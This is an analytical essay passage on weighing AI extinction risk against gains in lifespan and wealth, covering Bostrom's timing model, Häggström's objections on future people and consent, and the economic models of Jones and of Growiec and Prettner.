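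## Weighing the good outcome against the risk

Although people more often cite AGI as a reason to dismiss today's problems, some argue that those problems, above all ageing and disease, are the main reason to build superintelligence. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligence might be able to prevent most of those deaths. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, replies to Yudkowsky and Soares that everyone also dies if nobody builds it. He asks how large a risk of extinction could be worth taking for people alive today, and how long to wait before building it.

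Bostrom compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is deciding whether to have risky surgery. Without it, she has a small chance of dying each day, and the risk accumulates. Surgery might kill her, but if it works she gains many healthy years. She could wait for a better surgeon, but she might die first. Opponents of AI development sometimes compare it to Russian roulette instead. Bostrom thinks this is misleading, because someone who refuses to play Russian roulette is safe, while people who refuse to build superintelligence will still die of other causes.

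### The simplest calculation

The average person alive today has about 40 years left. Bostrom supposes that superintelligence could keep everyone's risk of dying at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07 percent a year. On that assumption, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Medicine might not advance that far, even with superintelligence.

Let *x* be the chance that launching a superintelligence immediately kills everyone. A launch then gives people (1 − *x*) × 1,400 years on average. This is more than 40 years if *x* is below 1 − 40/1,400, or about 97 percent.

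Bostrom's general condition for a launch to be worthwhile is:

*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ · *m*₁) / (*q*₁ · *m*₀)

Here *m*₀ is a person's yearly risk of dying without superintelligence, and *m*₁ is the yearly risk after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*₀ before the launch and *q*₁ after it. If the yearly risk never changes, life expectancy is 1 divided by that risk, so *m*₀ is 1/40 for a remaining life expectancy of 40 years.

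A more modest superintelligence might raise life expectancy only from 40 years to 60, without making each year any better. Then *m*₁ is 1/60, and the highest worthwhile risk is 1 − 40/60, or about 33 percent. If each year were also twice as good, the highest worthwhile risk would be about 67 percent.

The 97 percent figure gives a year of life in the distant future the same weight as next year. Many people care less about benefits that come later, and economists often represent this with a yearly discount rate. At a rate of 3 percent, the remaining life of someone with a constant yearly risk *m* is worth 1/(*m* + 0.03) years. That is 18.2 years without superintelligence and 32.6 with it, so the threshold falls from 97 percent to 1 − 18.2/32.6, or about 44 percent. Bostrom doesn't give this threshold, but it can be calculated from his figures. The same method lowers the threshold in the 60-year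 case from 33 percent to 15 percent.

### How long to wait

People can launch AGI now, later or never. In Bostrom's timing model, safety research reduces the risk by a constant fraction each year, but people go on dying in the meantime.

Suppose the risk is 50 percent and falls by a twentieth of its current level each year. Waiting one year lowers it by 2.5 percentage points. The average person has a 2.5 percent chance of dying during that year, but half the time the launch would have killed her anyway, so the chance of dying during the wait reduces her chance of a long life by about 1.25 points. Waiting is worthwhile because the gain in safety is larger than this loss. As the risk falls, each further year makes the launch safer by a smaller amount, and more of the people who die waiting would have survived the launch.

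The best moment to launch is when the risk has fallen to (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*), where *r* is the continuous rate at which it falls, about 0.051 in this example. That gives a delay of 8.8 years and a remaining risk of 32 percent. Discounting adds the discount rate to the bottom of the fraction, which lowers the target and lengthens the wait. Bostrom's formulas give these delays for a starting risk of 50 percent:

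| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay, no discounting | Best delay, 3% discounting |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 29 years |
| 5% | 8.8 years | 15.3 years |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years |

Without discounting, the best delay is short if safety research is very slow, because waiting achieves little, or very fast, because the work is soon done. A long delay is best only if the starting risk is high and research progresses at a moderate rate. If the risk fell by 5 percent a year, the best delay would be about 21 years for a starting risk of 95 percent, but there would be no reason to wait if the risk started at 20 percent.

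If each year of life after the launch were twice as good, the 15.3-year delay in the table would shrink to 5.7 years. But few people would accept a coin flip that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. To account for this caution, Bostrom also tries a version in which each extra year of life is worth somewhat less than the one before. With his middle estimate of this effect, the 5.7-year delay grows to about nine years.

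Bostrom expects a burst of progress in safety research once AGI exists, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is what he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means reaching AGI quickly and then pausing for some months or a few years before deploying it fully.

Tests could help decide when to end the pause. In one version of the model, a system with a 10 percent risk of catastrophe passes each test 90 percent of the time, and one with a 95 percent risk passes 5 percent of the time. Such tests would soon expose a very dangerous system but could hardly distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

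A medical breakthrough that didn't depend on superintelligence could justify waiting much longer to launch it. Suppose ordinary research cut age-related decline by 90 percent within five years. Bostrom calculates that people could then wait 50 years for a safer launch with no more risk of dying than they now face in ten years.

Bostrom also warns that a badly designed pause could do harm. The work might move to less cautious countries, or into the military if a ban exempted national security. If chips and algorithms kept improving during the pause, AI could advance dangerously fast once it ended. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He sees fewer of these dangers if a leading company pauses voluntarily, since that pause ends when a rival catches up. But the leading companies are only a few months apart, so such a pause would be short.

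### Whether future people count

All these results depend on the person-affecting view. Under this view, unlike the impersonal view, a choice is good or bad only because of its effects on people who exist now.

The person-affecting view fits some ordinary judgments. A couple who decide not to have a third child haven't harmed anyone, because no child exists to miss out. But suppose a government buries radioactive waste in drums that will leak in 300 years. Everyone the leak will kill is still unborn, so on a strict person-affecting view the government has done nothing wrong. The impersonal view avoids this result. But if more happy lives always make the world better, then an enormous population whose lives are barely worth living could be better than a small, very happy one. The philosopher Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion.

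The best launch date depends heavily on which of these views we take. On the impersonal view, deaths during the delay matter much less than whether humanity survives, so the main reason to hurry is that something else might cause extinction first. If that risk were 0.1 percent a year, the same formula would give a delay of about 64 years rather than 8.8, and the risk at launch would be 2 percent rather than 32 percent. This assumes that safety research keeps cutting the risk by 5 percent a year throughout the delay.

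Even a modest concern for future people makes a much longer delay acceptable. With a starting risk of 50 percent and no discounting, the 8.8-year delay gives people a life expectancy of about 774 years. If they would give up a tenth of that for future generations, they could wait about 22 years, and the risk at launch would fall to 16 percent.

Bostrom says that he considers only existing people and leaves the impersonal view for later work. In discussions of the paper, he has said that he wouldn't defend the person-affecting view as correct, but that it may be part of a more plausible mixture of views. He has also noted that governments spend far more on their current citizens than on people who might live thousands of years from now.

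Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about AI risk, isn't satisfied with this. In *Full speed ahead!*, Häggström (2026) is shocked that Bostrom leaves out the enormous number of people who might live in the future, because Bostrom's earlier work emphasised them. He accuses Bostrom of setting up a motte-and-bailey, which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. The bold claim would be that people should hurry, and the modest one would be that they should hurry if they accept one particular moral view.

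The accusation is partly fair. The paper's subtitle mentions existing people, and Bostrom writes in the conclusion that the analysis doesn't by itself support any policy. But he also sums up its practical implications in a slogan about speed, and readers will probably remember the slogan better than the qualification.

### Who gains and who decides

People's interests can differ widely from the average. If the risk starts at 50 percent and falls by 5 percent a year, someone who expects to live eight more years should want an immediate launch, while someone with 60 years left should want to wait about 15 years. Bostrom acknowledges this conflict and argues that giving extra weight to the worst-off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait.

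The opposite conclusion would follow if a life were more or less complete at 70. The old would then gain little from a launch, and the young could lose most of a normal life. Bostrom replies that extra years seem less valuable in old age mainly because of illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. Even now, many old people want to go on living. In one study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, more than two-thirds were unwilling to give up more than a month of their next year, even in exchange for excellent health.

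The calculation also assumes that everyone would get the new treatments. Suppose only one person in ten did, and the rest still had 40 years to live. Average life expectancy after a successful launch would be 176 years, so launching would raise the average as long as the risk was below 77 percent. But nine people in ten would face that risk without gaining any extra years.

Averages also obscure the difference between a risk of extinction and the certain death of most people. Bostrom notes that the probability of doom in his model can also mean the expected share of people who die. A 97 percent chance that everyone dies is then equivalent to certain death for 97 percent of people and 1,400 years of life for the other 3 percent. Almost everyone would reject the second option as monstrous. Yet it would leave about 250 million people who could have children, so anyone who cares about humanity's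 future should think the 97 percent chance of extinction is even worse.

In reply to this comparison, Bostrom says that his simplest model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable. He adds that killing people at random may be wrong in a way that allowing a technology to develop is not. That may partly explain why the second deal horrifies people, but it gives no reason to accept the first.

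A patient normally decides for herself whether to have risky surgery, but whoever launches a superintelligence takes the risk for everybody. Häggström objects that Bostrom doesn't mention consent. He accepts that requiring every person on Earth to agree would amount to a permanent ban, so he asks for the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. This seems reasonable for an irreversible decision about everyone's life. A vote wouldn't fully solve the problem of consent, because healthy people could outvote dying people who don't want a delay. But nobody has held such a vote, and in practice a few companies and governments are making the decision.

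People also care about more than how long they live. Bostrom considers an old woman who would accept a later launch for her grandchildren's sake. He replies that young people love their parents and grandparents too, so the two effects may roughly cancel out. Häggström objects that this covers only people alive today, and he also cares about future generations. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 percent chance of an AI apocalypse in 2030 in return for living to 1,000.

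He gives no survey to support this, but it is plausible. Heart patients routinely accept a 1 percent or higher risk of death for a much smaller gain. People who refused Häggström's bargain would therefore probably do so because their children, their country and everything else they cared about would be at stake too, rather than because they placed little value on their own future.

### How much wealth is worth the risk

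Bostrom measures the benefits of superintelligence mainly in years of life. Economists have also asked how much risk people should take to become much richer. *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones 2023, published in *American Economic Review: Insights* in 2024) shows that the answer depends heavily on how quickly the value of extra consumption falls as people get richer.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, first imagines an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent for each year people use it, but also brings a yearly risk of extinction. He estimates from what people pay to avoid danger that Americans value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. A 1 percent risk is therefore as bad as losing 6 percent of consumption, which is less than the 10 percent gain, so people should use the AI. A 2 percent risk is as bad as losing 12 percent, so they should shut it down immediately.

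At a risk of 1 percent, people should stop once they are rich enough to value a year of life at ten years' consumption. How soon that happens depends on what economists call the curvature of utility:

- With logarithmic utility, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being. People would use the AI for 40 years and become 55 times richer, with a one-in-three chance of extinction along the way.
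- With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, each doubling adds only half as much as the one before. People would stop after four and a half years, when they were 57 percent richer and had taken a 4 percent risk.

In the second case, well-being has a ceiling. If Americans' present well-being is 6 on Jones's scale, the ceiling is 7, so even infinite wealth would make life only a sixth better. If people would otherwise never get any richer, they should accept a risk of at most 1 − 6/7, or 14 percent, to reach the ceiling at once. But Jones assumes consumption would grow 2 percent a year even without AI, gradually bringing people closer to the ceiling. This halves the acceptable risk to about 7 percent.

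Growiec and Prettner reach even more cautious results in the study that contains their decision tree. They compare ordinary growth of 1.75 percent a year with growth of 30 percent under a well-aligned AI, and discount the future by 3 percent a year. With logarithmic utility, a planner acting for humanity should accept an immediate extinction risk of up to 45 percent. With a coefficient of 1.5, which they consider realistic, the limit falls to 0.28 percent.

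The 0.28 percent limit depends on how far above a minimum level of consumption people are assumed to live. At that minimum, life in Growiec and Prettner's model is worth no more than death, and their results imply that people today consume about 47,000 times as much. With a coefficient of 1.5, this puts present well-being at 99.5 percent of its ceiling, so even unlimited wealth could hardly improve anyone's life. It also implies that people value a year of life at about 430 years' worth of consumption, compared with Jones's six. If people today consumed only 100 times the minimum, the acceptable risk would be about 6 percent. Growiec and Prettner have good reason to say that the benefits of wealth level off, but 0.28 percent is much too precise a limit to rely on.

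Their case for spending more on safety is stronger because it doesn't need a ceiling on utility. Even with logarithmic utility, they find that people who could otherwise expect 30 percent growth should give up 87.5 percent of their consumption every year to remove a 10 percent risk of immediate extinction. This is less absurd than it sounds, because people would still have an eighth of what they could have had, and an economy growing that fast would make up the difference in about seven years.

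### Why longer life changes the answer

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does. Someone who is already rich gains little from a second house, but she may gain a great deal from another 20 healthy years. In Jones's words, longer life and extinction risk are "in the same units".

In Jones's second model, people take a one-time risk in return for 10 percent growth. With a coefficient of 2, they should accept a risk of up to 4.9 percent. If AI also halved the yearly risk of dying from 1 percent to 0.5 percent, the limit would rise to 29 percent. Most of the increase comes from longer life. He discounts the future by 1 percent a year on top of mortality, so a constant stream of good years is worth 1/0.02, or 50 years, before the change and 1/0.015, or about 67 years, after it. That gain would justify a risk of 25 percent even if nobody became richer.

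| Model | Result of a successful launch | Risk-aversion coefficient | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jones | 10% growth | About 1 (logarithmic) | 35% |
| Jones | 10% growth | 2 | 4.9% |
| Jones | 10% growth, mortality halved | 2 | 29% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1 (logarithmic) | 45% |
| Growiec and Prettner | 30% growth | 1.5 | 0.28% |

Growiec and Prettner discuss longer life only briefly. They treat it as a reduction in the risk of extinction from other causes, such as asteroids and nuclear war, and reply that AI is probably far more dangerous than those. This is a good answer for someone who cares only about humanity's survival, but it doesn't address a person's own risk of dying, which is about 2.5 percent a year in Bostrom's model and comes mostly from illnesses that would never threaten the species.

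Jones found that giving more weight to future generations can raise the acceptable risk from AI, which seems to contradict the usual case for caution. If AI brings only wealth, the extra weight lowers the acceptable risk, from 7 percent to 3 percent with a coefficient of 2 and infinite wealth. But if AI also halves mortality, the acceptable risk rises from 30 percent to 91 percent, because every later generation would live longer too.

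This happens because Jones lets people choose only between using the AI now and never using it. He acknowledges this when he says that it may be best to wait until the risk is lower. If people could launch a much safer AI in 50 years, nearly all future generations would still get the longer lives. The delay would mainly hurt those who died during it, including most of today's old people, and Bostrom's argument for haste is strongest for them.
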